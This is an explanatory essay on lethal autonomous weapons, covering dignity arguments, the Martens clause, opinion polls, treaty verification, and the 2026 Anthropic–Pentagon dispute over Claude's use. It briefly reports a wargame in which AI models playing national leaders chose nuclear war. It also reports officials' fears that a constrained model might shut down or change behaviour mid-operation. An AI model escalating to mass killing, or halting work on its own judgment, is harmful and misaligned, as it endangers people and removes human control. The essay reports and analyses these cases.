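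Even if they did, the payments might not change how armies behave. The 1996 settlement over Flight 655 paid at most $300,000 for each victim. At that rate, killing the eleven mourners would cost $3.3 million, which a large army could treat as an ordinary expense. Human Rights Watch also objects that compensation without fault neither condemns anyone nor recognises that someone wronged the victims. Crootof doesn't intend compensation to replace criminal trials, and would still prosecute an officer who was reckless or meant to kill. But if everyone had been careful, no individual would be guilty, and the families would receive money and perhaps an apology from the state.

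## Is it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill?

Some people would object to using an autonomous weapon against human beings even if it killed fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do and a court could always hold someone responsible for the remaining mistakes. The ICRC, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), separates ethical objections "independent of technological capability" from those that better engineering might remove. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, treated whether it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill as the overriding question. If it is wrong, he argued, nothing else can justify the weapon, however well it works.

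Opponents usually express the objection in terms of human dignity, the worth that every person has by being human. Human Rights Watch argues that killing someone without taking account of their worth undermines dignity, so how the decision is made matters as well as the result. This argument combines three complaints: the weapon reduces its victims to data, nobody who understands the value of a life decides to end it, and the victim can't ask anyone for mercy. Each complaint needs testing against killings that the law of war already accepts. A complaint that applies equally to an artillery shell may be a good objection to war, but it isn't specific to autonomous weapons.

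### Reducing people to data

Human Rights Watch objects to "digital dehumanisation", arguing that nobody considers the value of an individual's life, either when the makers write the target profile or when the weapon attacks. Stop Killer Robots adds that a machine does not distinguish a "who" from a "what".

Many older weapons use even less information about their victims. An artillery crew may know only the map coordinates of a trench, a cruise missile flies to the coordinates of a barracks, and a pressure mine reacts to weight. If using numbers to kill people were the problem, all three would be at least as bad as a sentry gun that recognises a human outline.

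The two cases still differ in why a particular person dies. The artillery crew fires because an officer has judged that enemy soldiers are in the trench, while the sentry gun fires when someone's outline matches a profile, perhaps months after an officer switched it on. But this difference is about who makes the judgement and when, not whether a computer stores the victim as data.

The complaint about data also applies to software such as Lavender, even if an officer approves each strike. It doesn't clearly apply to a drone that targets lorries, because its software has no information about the driver. Yet it would be strange to conclude that killing the driver this way is more respectful than using a sentry gun. Knowing someone as an individual doesn't guarantee respect either, since a soldier who murders a neighbour out of hatred may know the victim's name, face and family.

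### Killing without understanding what a life is worth

Heyns argued that a human being must decide to use lethal force and must bear the moral burden of each life lost. When presenting his report, he told the UN Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He pointed out that people let machines call the lines in tennis but not decide court cases, and that legal systems generally avoid trying people in their absence.

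The philosopher Peter Asaro made a similar argument in 2012, based on how the law works. Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, explains that Asaro contrasts the law of war with the explicit rules of chess. To decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, for example, someone has to interpret what that civilian is doing and why. Asaro concludes that the law assumes a human will make this judgement. By this argument, as Heyns summarises it, any killing decided by a machine is arbitrary, even if a human would have made the same choice. Asaro also thinks people understand the value of life partly because they have lost others and will die themselves.

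A cruise missile fired at a barracks passes this test, because a person chose the target and could think about the people inside. An anti-personnel mine fails it, because nobody decides anything when the victim steps on it. Heyns says this was among the reasons states banned such mines, though the main reason was probably that they killed and maimed civilians for years after wars had ended.

The soldier who kills in hatred is a harder case because he can understand what a life is worth but ignores it. If the killer must actually consider the victim's worth, his killing fails the test, and so does much ordinary killing in war, including most artillery fire. If the killer only needs to be able to consider it, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon passes too, because the officer is a human being who knows that people will probably die.

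Opponents could reply that the officer must decide about the particular people who will be killed, but an artillery crew doesn't know who is in the trench. A more reasonable requirement is that a person decides to attack a known group at a known place, shortly before the weapon strikes. An autonomous drone that searches one trench for two minutes might meet this requirement, while one that searches a district for nine hours would not. Understood this way, the complaint is a strong reason to limit how long and how widely these weapons search, but it doesn't show that every use of them against soldiers is wrong.

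Heyns also argued from history that the leaders who made the main military decisions in the world wars founded the United Nations after seeing the devastation. He thought the world had avoided another global war partly because people had to bear responsibility for killing. This is hard to test, because nuclear weapons, trade and alliances may also explain the long peace between the great powers.

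### No one to ask for mercy

In a 2017 article that Sharkey discusses, Heyns argued that a person targeted by an autonomous weapon can't appeal to the enemy's humanity. Like the ICRC, he valued soldiers' freedom to spare someone they could lawfully kill. In his 2013 report, he warned against judging machines only by the minimum the law requires.

People killed by shells, cruise missiles or mines have no chance to plead for their lives either, and a sniper's victim may never know that anyone is aiming. An army can lawfully kill people who have no chance to plead, and armies do so all the time. A soldier who kills out of hatred could in theory listen to a plea, but that does little to help his victim.

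How much mercy autonomous weapons would remove therefore depends on what they replace. If an army uses them instead of artillery, they remove almost none. If it uses them instead of piloted drones or infantry, they remove the chance that an attacker will take pity on a target, which saved the Russian soldier in Bakhmut. Engineers could program a drone to spare some lawful targets, such as anyone running away unarmed. That could save lives, even if many people would hesitate to call it mercy.

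This complaint is more convincing than the one about data, because people in real wars have benefited from soldiers' mercy. But nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy, or how often they kill people whom a machine following the law would have spared.

### Doubts about relying on dignity

Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but doubts that the case against them should rest on dignity alone. One reason is that the word has several meanings. In human rights law, dignity is a worth nobody can lose, but people also say humiliating treatment robs someone of dignity. Another reason is that other weapons and technologies also violate dignity. She concludes that opponents should combine appeals to dignity with arguments about what the machines can do and how they might make war more likely.

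The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose work Sharkey reviews, complains that some writers use "dignity" to mean the whole of morality, or just to express disgust. He limits it to a few basic individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in constant dread, but people also dread piloted drones and missiles. He worries less about soldiers because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, but this is unconvincing for conscripts, who often can't.

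Another critic, Pop, considers the idea that being killed by something of lower rank is degrading. That would explain why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a hateful soldier, but Pop notes that opponents of the weapons don't make this argument. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that simply asserting a threat to dignity assumes what opponents need to prove. They have to identify a morally relevant difference between a human killer and a machine. Lim doubts that emotion is that difference, because soldiers may not feel compassion when they fire, and anger can make them treat an enemy worse.

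Sparrow tries to provide the missing argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He thinks that enemies owe each other minimal respect even while they fight, and that sending a machine to choose whom to kill denies them that respect. He admits that this idea has weaker foundations than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed, but considers them strong enough to support a ban. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. For example, mutilating a dead soldier's body doesn't hurt the soldier, but people widely understand it as an insult. Using a machine to kill someone could be wrong in a similar way if people generally see it as degrading.

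This account is better than the complaint about data, but it makes the wrong depend on conventions, which change. People who grow up with autonomous machines may not feel insulted by them.

### Would the victims prefer fewer deaths?

Suppose an army is about to attack a district of 10,000 civilians. Soldiers would wrongly kill 100 of them, and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 60. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so using the machines lowers each civilian's risk of death from 1% to 0.6%. Most residents would probably choose the machines, and the 40 people who survived as a result would have little reason to object on grounds of dignity. Heyns acknowledged this argument, writing that if the technology saves lives, rejecting it could amount to failing to protect life properly.

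The numbers are invented, but a moral objection that is supposed to hold whatever the numbers has to deal with the case.

One reply is that people refuse some methods even when those methods save lives, as many would refuse torture. But torture adds a harm of its own, whereas a quick death from a drone isn't obviously worse for the victim than a quick death from a rifle. The comparison assumes that a machine's decision to kill is a serious extra wrong, which is what opponents are trying to show.

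A more practical reply is that the army needn't choose between dignity and saving lives. If software recognises civilians better than soldiers do, the army could let it block attacks while still requiring a person to approve each one. A wrongful killing would then usually require the software and the person to make the same mistake. This would save lives and keep the human decision, provided the person didn't simply approve whatever the software allowed. The conflict would remain only where nobody can take part in time, for instance because communications are jammed.

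Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), question the comparison. They argue that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them. Killing becomes a routine technical process that someone else has authorised, so those involved feel less moral restraint. They think writers who expect more humane wars are idealising the technology. In the imagined district, the army might save 40 lives in one attack and then attack more often because killing had become easier. The extra attacks could outweigh the benefit, but this is a prediction about consequences that evidence could prove wrong.

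Rosert and Sauer, who favour a ban, argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the campaign should put dignity first. Campaigners who object mainly that the machines can't tell civilians from combatants, they argue, will have to accept the machines once they can. This is good advice about strategy, but it doesn't show that the dignity argument is correct.

On balance, the dignity objection supports keeping a human decision wherever doing so would lead to few additional deaths, especially when the targets are people. It isn't strong enough to settle the matter if requiring a human decision would clearly lead to many more deaths.

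### The Martens clause

The law has a place for such moral objections. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states couldn't agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a compromise, now called the Martens clause. It applies established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to cases that no treaty covers.

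Lawyers disagree about whether these words can make a weapon illegal without a more specific rule. Heyns thought they could, and he called the clause binding and wrote that it prohibits weapons that run counter to public conscience. Human Rights Watch reads the principles of humanity as a duty to respect human life and dignity, which it thinks autonomous weapons would violate.

On a narrower reading, the clause is only a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain took roughly this position when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, arguing that opponents of the weapons had to point to a customary rule prohibiting them. In its 1996 opinion, the court said the clause had proved effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But it didn't use the clause to declare nuclear weapons illegal in every case, and it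 couldn't decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

Michael Schmitt, who defends the use of existing law, argued in 2013 that the clause now has little effect because states have adopted detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and weapons since it was written. He considered it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon could comply with all of these rules and still be illegal under the clause alone. Opponents reply that no treaty deals specifically with machines that choose their targets. The two sides therefore disagree about whether general rules on attacks already "cover" these weapons.

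Asaro also draws on a rule from the Hague Convention of 1907 that fighters must have a person in command of them. But an army can meet this rule by putting an officer in charge of its drones, so the rule doesn't clearly require a human to decide on each killing.

No international court seems to have banned a weapon based on the Martens clause alone. The clause has been more useful as an argument for new treaties. Campaigners against blinding lasers appealed to public conscience in the 1990s, and states responded by banning those weapons by treaty. Even on the narrower reading of the clause, governments can treat public revulsion as a reason to do the same for autonomous weapons.

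### What the public thinks

ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control, describes an "almost universal repugnance" that could drive a movement for a ban. Polls find that most people oppose these weapons, but nowhere near all.

In late 2020, the market research company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for Stop Killer Robots. It explained that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, and asked how people felt about their use in war. Of those surveyed, 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure. In its survey two years earlier, across 26 countries, 61% were opposed. About two-thirds of the opponents in 2020, or roughly four in ten of everyone surveyed, said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed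 to kill. Just over half of the opponents said the weapons would be unaccountable.

The question didn't mention any benefits or say whether the targets would be people. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how much such details matter by randomly assigning Americans different scenarios. They were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. He concluded that campaigners should make only modest claims about what the public thinks of a technology that few people know about.

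The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The most autonomous use was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

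| Country | AI studies satellite pictures to find supply routes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
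| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain. People in all nine countries agreed, mostly strongly, that machines should never make such decisions alone. Many people must have accepted this principle and still found the weapon fairly appropriate.

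The wording may explain part of this. The system was defensive, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or missiles as well as soldiers. People also easily agree with noble-sounding statements. Jungherr and colleagues expect a stronger link between people's principles and their answers if the question were about an attacking weapon. The share who said they couldn't assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with strong principled objections were more likely to leave all six unanswered. The averages therefore probably overstate somewhat how favourable the public is.

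Ratings of the autonomous system were linked to people's principles, but more strongly to their general attitudes to AI. People whose principled opposition was one standard deviation (a common measure of how spread out answers are) above average rated the system about 0.17 points lower, while those equally far above average in seeing AI as good for society rated it about 0.74 points higher. This can't establish what caused what, but it suggests that views on these weapons could shift as people's everyday experience of AI changes.

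Such surveys can't show that letting a machine kill is wrong or acceptable, since majorities have supported terrible things before. They are more relevant to the Martens clause, though it is unclear whether the clause's "public conscience" means a majority in a poll or a settled conviction that people would keep even when their own soldiers were threatened. If Sparrow is right that disrespect depends partly on convention, the surveys are also some evidence of whether people would see being killed by a machine as an insult.

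But for that purpose, researchers have mostly asked the wrong people. The nine-country study didn't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and few of its participants are likely to face an autonomous weapon soon. Researchers could ask soldiers and civilians near a front line how much extra risk of death they would accept to have a person rather than a machine decide whether to kill them. No one seems to have published such a survey.

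## Would a treaty restrain anyone?

Supporters want a treaty to protect people from autonomous weapons and to make wars less likely and less dangerous. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that these weapons would tempt governments to use force, speed up crises beyond human control and spread easily to other states and armed groups. Both belong to ICRAC, a group of experts that campaigns for robot arms control. A treaty could prevent these dangers only if the right states joined and could tell whether the others were obeying it.

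### Wars without soldiers at risk

A government that sends machines into battle loses fewer soldiers, so it risks less anger at home. Altmann and Sauer accept that this is already true of piloted drones, and that a cheap weapon isn't necessarily used more often. They worry about combining low casualties and low cost with swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another and can attack from many directions at once. Because a swarm is hard to stop, each side in a crisis would have a reason to attack first.

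The best evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, and it is mixed. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out roughly 400 drone strikes but only a handful of known ground raids in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with. Without drones, it probably wouldn't have sent soldiers on 400 raids, though it might have used cruise missiles or crewed aircraft for some of the strikes.

Losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In experimental wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, teams also responded with more restraint to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

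Drones may make small attacks more common while making some of them less likely to grow into wars. These effects come mostly from removing the crew from the aircraft, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave them largely unchanged. Autonomy would mainly let a government send more drones, because it would no longer need a pilot for each one.

### Escalation faster than leaders can react

Suppose two hostile navies each keep a swarm near the other's ships. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether the other is attacking, and waiting could mean losing the whole swarm. Altmann and Sauer point out that sunlight glinting off metal could look like a rocket flame. If one swarm fired, the other would fire back, and the two countries could be in what strategists call a "flash war" before anyone in either capital knew about the glint.

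Neither side's software would have to be faulty. Altmann and Sauer cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27% above. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $14 million after 50 rounds. The navies couldn't easily test for a similar interaction, since neither would let the other see its software.

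A person eventually noticed the textbook's price, and stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers that suspend trading in a crash. An exchange can impose those on every trader, but no authority can suspend a battle between two countries. Cold War leaders had no circuit breaker either, but missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave people a chance to catch false alarms. American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening, once because someone had loaded a training tape by accident.

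RAND, an American research institute, explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and chose how much autonomy to give their machines. Some chose more autonomy to show the enemy that they were serious, and the machines' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate. It also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

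The most worrying result is that players used autonomy as a threat, because it means leaders might remove human control at the most dangerous moment. But RAND calls its report exploratory, and one game can show only that such escalation is possible, not how likely it is. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists the usual weaknesses of wargames, including few repetitions, uncontrolled variables and players who are keener to act than real leaders.

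League and Dawson also show how much a game's rules can affect its outcome. They had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. The models were playing leaders, not controlling autonomous weapons, and the researchers ran each version only a few times. Still, a result that depends so heavily on the instructions is a reason not to read too much into any single game.

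Real events offer only hints of this danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The exchange went no further because both belonged to the same side, but between enemies it might have. The danger also requires two sides with fast autonomous weapons, so Altmann and Sauer say it wouldn't arise in a war against an enemy who has none.

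### Cheap weapons for armed groups

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium, special factories and years of work, which gives other governments chances to try to stop it. Autonomous weapons offer few such chances. Altmann and Sauer note that the sensors and computers are ordinary commercial products, and that anyone who steals the software can copy it without effort. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016.

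Armed groups can also manage with worse weapons than armies can. An army that wants to obey the law has to know how often its drone mistakes a bus for a lorry, but a group that wants to kill people in a market doesn't need to. Altmann and Sauer expected such groups to use autonomous weapons both indiscriminately and for assassinations.

The parts for autonomous weapons have since become cheaper and better. The minicomputers in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian firms sell modules that complete a drone's final dive. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State have all used armed drones, but there seems to be no confirmed case of an armed group using one that chose its own targets. A piloted quadcopter is often good enough for a group whose enemies have little jamming equipment, so it may have less reason to add autonomy than the armies in Ukraine do.

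A treaty wouldn't bind armed groups, and it couldn't remove software already on the internet. It could reduce the supply of finished weapons by forbidding states to make or export them. That would do more to keep sophisticated drone swarms away from armed groups than to stop someone with a hobby drone and a downloaded recognition program.

### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos and measure warships, but an armed drone can look the same whether a pilot or software chooses the target. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference may be a single checkbox on the operator's screen. No army wants foreigners to read its weapons' software. Even if one agreed, it could show inspectors the piloted version and load the autonomous one minutes after they left.

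A drone's hardware occasionally helps reveal that it was autonomous. A drone with a camera and a powerful computer but no antenna, like the wrecked ones Ukraine examined, probably flew without an operator. But a drone with an antenna can still choose its own target, so a government that wanted to cheat could fit every drone with a cheap radio.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann therefore proposed in 2013 that states should keep records of attacks instead of opening their weapons to inspection. They called the recorder a "glass box", by analogy with an aircraft's black box. For a piloted attack on a lorry, it would work roughly like this:

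1. The control station saves what the operator saw, the command to attack, the time, and who gave the command.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different hash.
3. The army immediately sends the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
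4. If another state later alleges that the drone chose the lorry itself, the army hands over the record. The international body calculates the hash again and compares it with the original.

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the army sent the hash. If the video shows an operator marking the lorry and ordering the attack, that is good evidence that the attack was legal. The record would also help courts and families learn who made the decision. With some changes, the method could also work under a treaty that allows some autonomous weapons, since the army could record the target profile, area and time limit at launch.

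But a hash can't prove that the record was true when it was made. An army could attach an operator's command to an attack that the software had already chosen, or pay someone to press "approve" for every attack. It could also leave illegal attacks out of the system and deny that the drones were its own. If a drone loses its radio link and then explodes, only the record from before the link was lost survives, so investigators might not learn what happened in the last kilometre.

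Random checks would make regular cheating riskier. Suppose an army submits hashes for all its attacks, and 5% of the records contain a fault that inspectors would recognise. If the inspectors examine 50 records chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one faulty record. If only 1% of the records are faulty, the chance falls to about 40%. Altmann and Sauer propose a less demanding version, in which a state would hand over records only in suspected cases. Even so, a country at war may refuse, because the videos would show its enemy how it fights.

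Glass boxes would therefore be most useful to governments that want to prove they are obeying the rules, and would catch careless cheats more often than determined ones. A treaty would depend heavily on states wanting to keep it. That isn't a decisive objection, because the bans on landmines and blinding lasers also lack strong inspection systems.

### Why some bans have held better than others

| Weapon | Treaty | Have the United States, Russia and China joined? | What happened |
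|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | All three | No army is known to have made them a regular weapon |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | None | Members destroyed over 55 million mines, but five left in 2025–26 |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | None | Most members have kept to it, but Russia and Ukraine, which never joined, have both used them |

Altmann and Sauer see the ban on blinding lasers as a model. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, so it is weak evidence about a ban on a weapon they badly want.

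Landmines are a better test. Armies had used them for generations, and they are cheap and useful to a small army defending a long border. More than 160 states nevertheless joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which ended nearly all legal trade in them. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before rising again with new wars. The treaty even influenced the United States, which never joined but promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. The US dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and then agreed in November 2024 to give such mines to Ukraine.

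After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided to leave the treaty, arguing that they shouldn't give up a weapon that Russia was using. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawals in 2025, and these took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Under the treaty, a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the country leaving is at war, so Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step that the text doesn't provide for.

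Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode on landing but can go off later when someone picks them up. When Ukraine ran short of artillery shells in 2023, the United States sent it cluster munitions from its own stocks.

The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are bad news for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The governments that left wanted mines because a larger neighbour uses them, and they have the same reason to want armed drones. The narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would face the same pressure, since anti-personnel mines target people too. But the great majority of members stayed in the landmine treaty, and the five that left had to announce it and wait six months. A treaty can restrain states in ordinary times even if some of them leave when they expect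 an invasion. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the rule against leaving during a war, though Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty shows that a desperate government may not respect it.

### A strong treaty without the major powers, or a weak one with them

In 2017 Altmann and Sauer saw a chance to act early, because no state had yet pulled far ahead and none openly argued for deploying these weapons. That chance has largely passed. Russia has probably used such drones in combat, Ukraine is testing its own, and after the November 2026 conference states still have not decided whether a future agreement will be binding.

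Supporters could negotiate a strong treaty in another forum without the major powers, as happened with landmines, or accept whatever the United States and Russia will sign. The better choice depends on which danger they most want to prevent.

A treaty without the major powers would do almost nothing to prevent flash wars, because it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to field rival swarms. It could also leave its members feeling exposed. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

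Even a narrow agreement among rivals would do more to reduce the risk of escalation. They could agree to keep their swarms apart, or to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Altmann and Sauer considered this option and thought states would refuse because they would lose too much military capability. That seems right for a general limit on swarms but too pessimistic about nuclear weapons, because each side has a strong interest in keeping the other from fearing a surprise attack on its nuclear forces.

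Some precautions don't need an agreement. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a wargame about accidents between American and Chinese drones and uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or cheated. A rule that keeps a country's drones from crashing into a rival's helps that country even if the rival doesn't follow it.

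A strong treaty could do more to limit the spread of these weapons and their use on people. If the countries that make and export drones joined, fewer finished weapons would reach armed groups and police forces. The treaty would bind its members, and companies and banks might avoid the trade even in countries that hadn't joined, as many did with cluster munitions. A weak treaty that allowed everything armies already do could make matters worse by officially approving those practices.

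States could agree on both a strict treaty for those willing to join and separate safety rules with the countries that stay outside. The treaty would still need some important drone-making countries among its members, because a ban signed only by countries without such weapons would restrain very little.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In August 2017, 116 leaders of AI and robotics companies urged the United Nations to do more about autonomous weapons. No treaty followed, but suppliers can set their own limits by prohibiting certain uses of their products, as Anthropic tried to do with the American military.

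The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

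On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use a law on essential production to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon sent the formal designation on 4 March.

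Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. He also thought surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible.

The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do and that a company shouldn't add further limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations (Liang, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception, even in the middle of an operation. Michael also feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic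 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

In a court filing reported by Axios' *Anthropic*, Anthropic said it couldn't do what Michael feared because it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see how the Pentagon used a deployed model. Its ban on autonomous warfare was therefore only a contractual promise that it had no technical means of enforcing.

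An army shouldn't depend on a supplier that might object to a use in wartime, and a company shouldn't have to sell a product for a task it thinks the product can't do safely. Ending the contract could have met both concerns, and both sides agreed the Pentagon was free to do that. The court cases were about whether the Pentagon could also punish the company.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

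On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that on 4 March, after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

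On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and ruining an operation. The 2018 law he applied defines risk more broadly. The majority read it to cover anyone who designs a product not to perform some function, even with good intentions. The judges said Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version of Claude. They also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

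Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The court seems not to have ruled by early December, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

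### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline. It accepted the clause on lawful use but negotiated safeguards. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, these reportedly forbid using the models for mass surveillance within the United States or to direct fully autonomous weapons. The models must also run in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearance work inside the Pentagon.

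On paper, OpenAI obtained limits close to those Anthropic had demanded. But the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a safeguard conflicts with a lawful order. Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI's only remedy for a violation is to end the contract, and Anthropic's experience shows that walking away can hurt a company. Less is known about other companies' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

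The requirement to run the model in the cloud may restrain the Pentagon more than the written promise. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so the model can't choose its target. The model could still select targets at a headquarters and send them to drones before launch, and only the promise would prevent that.

Even a limit that every American company accepted would cover only part of the problem. The drones in Ukraine mostly use small recognition programs on cheap chips, not large language models. Anyone can download capable Chinese models and run them without the makers' permission. Anthropic's terms did not prevent the military from using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, because people still approved the strikes.

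Rosen and Duffy both conclude that contracts are a poor substitute for law. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" supports their conclusion. It includes autonomous weapons because no American law forbids them, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. If Congress banned some of these weapons, or the United States joined a treaty that did, the clause would no longer cover them in any company's contract.
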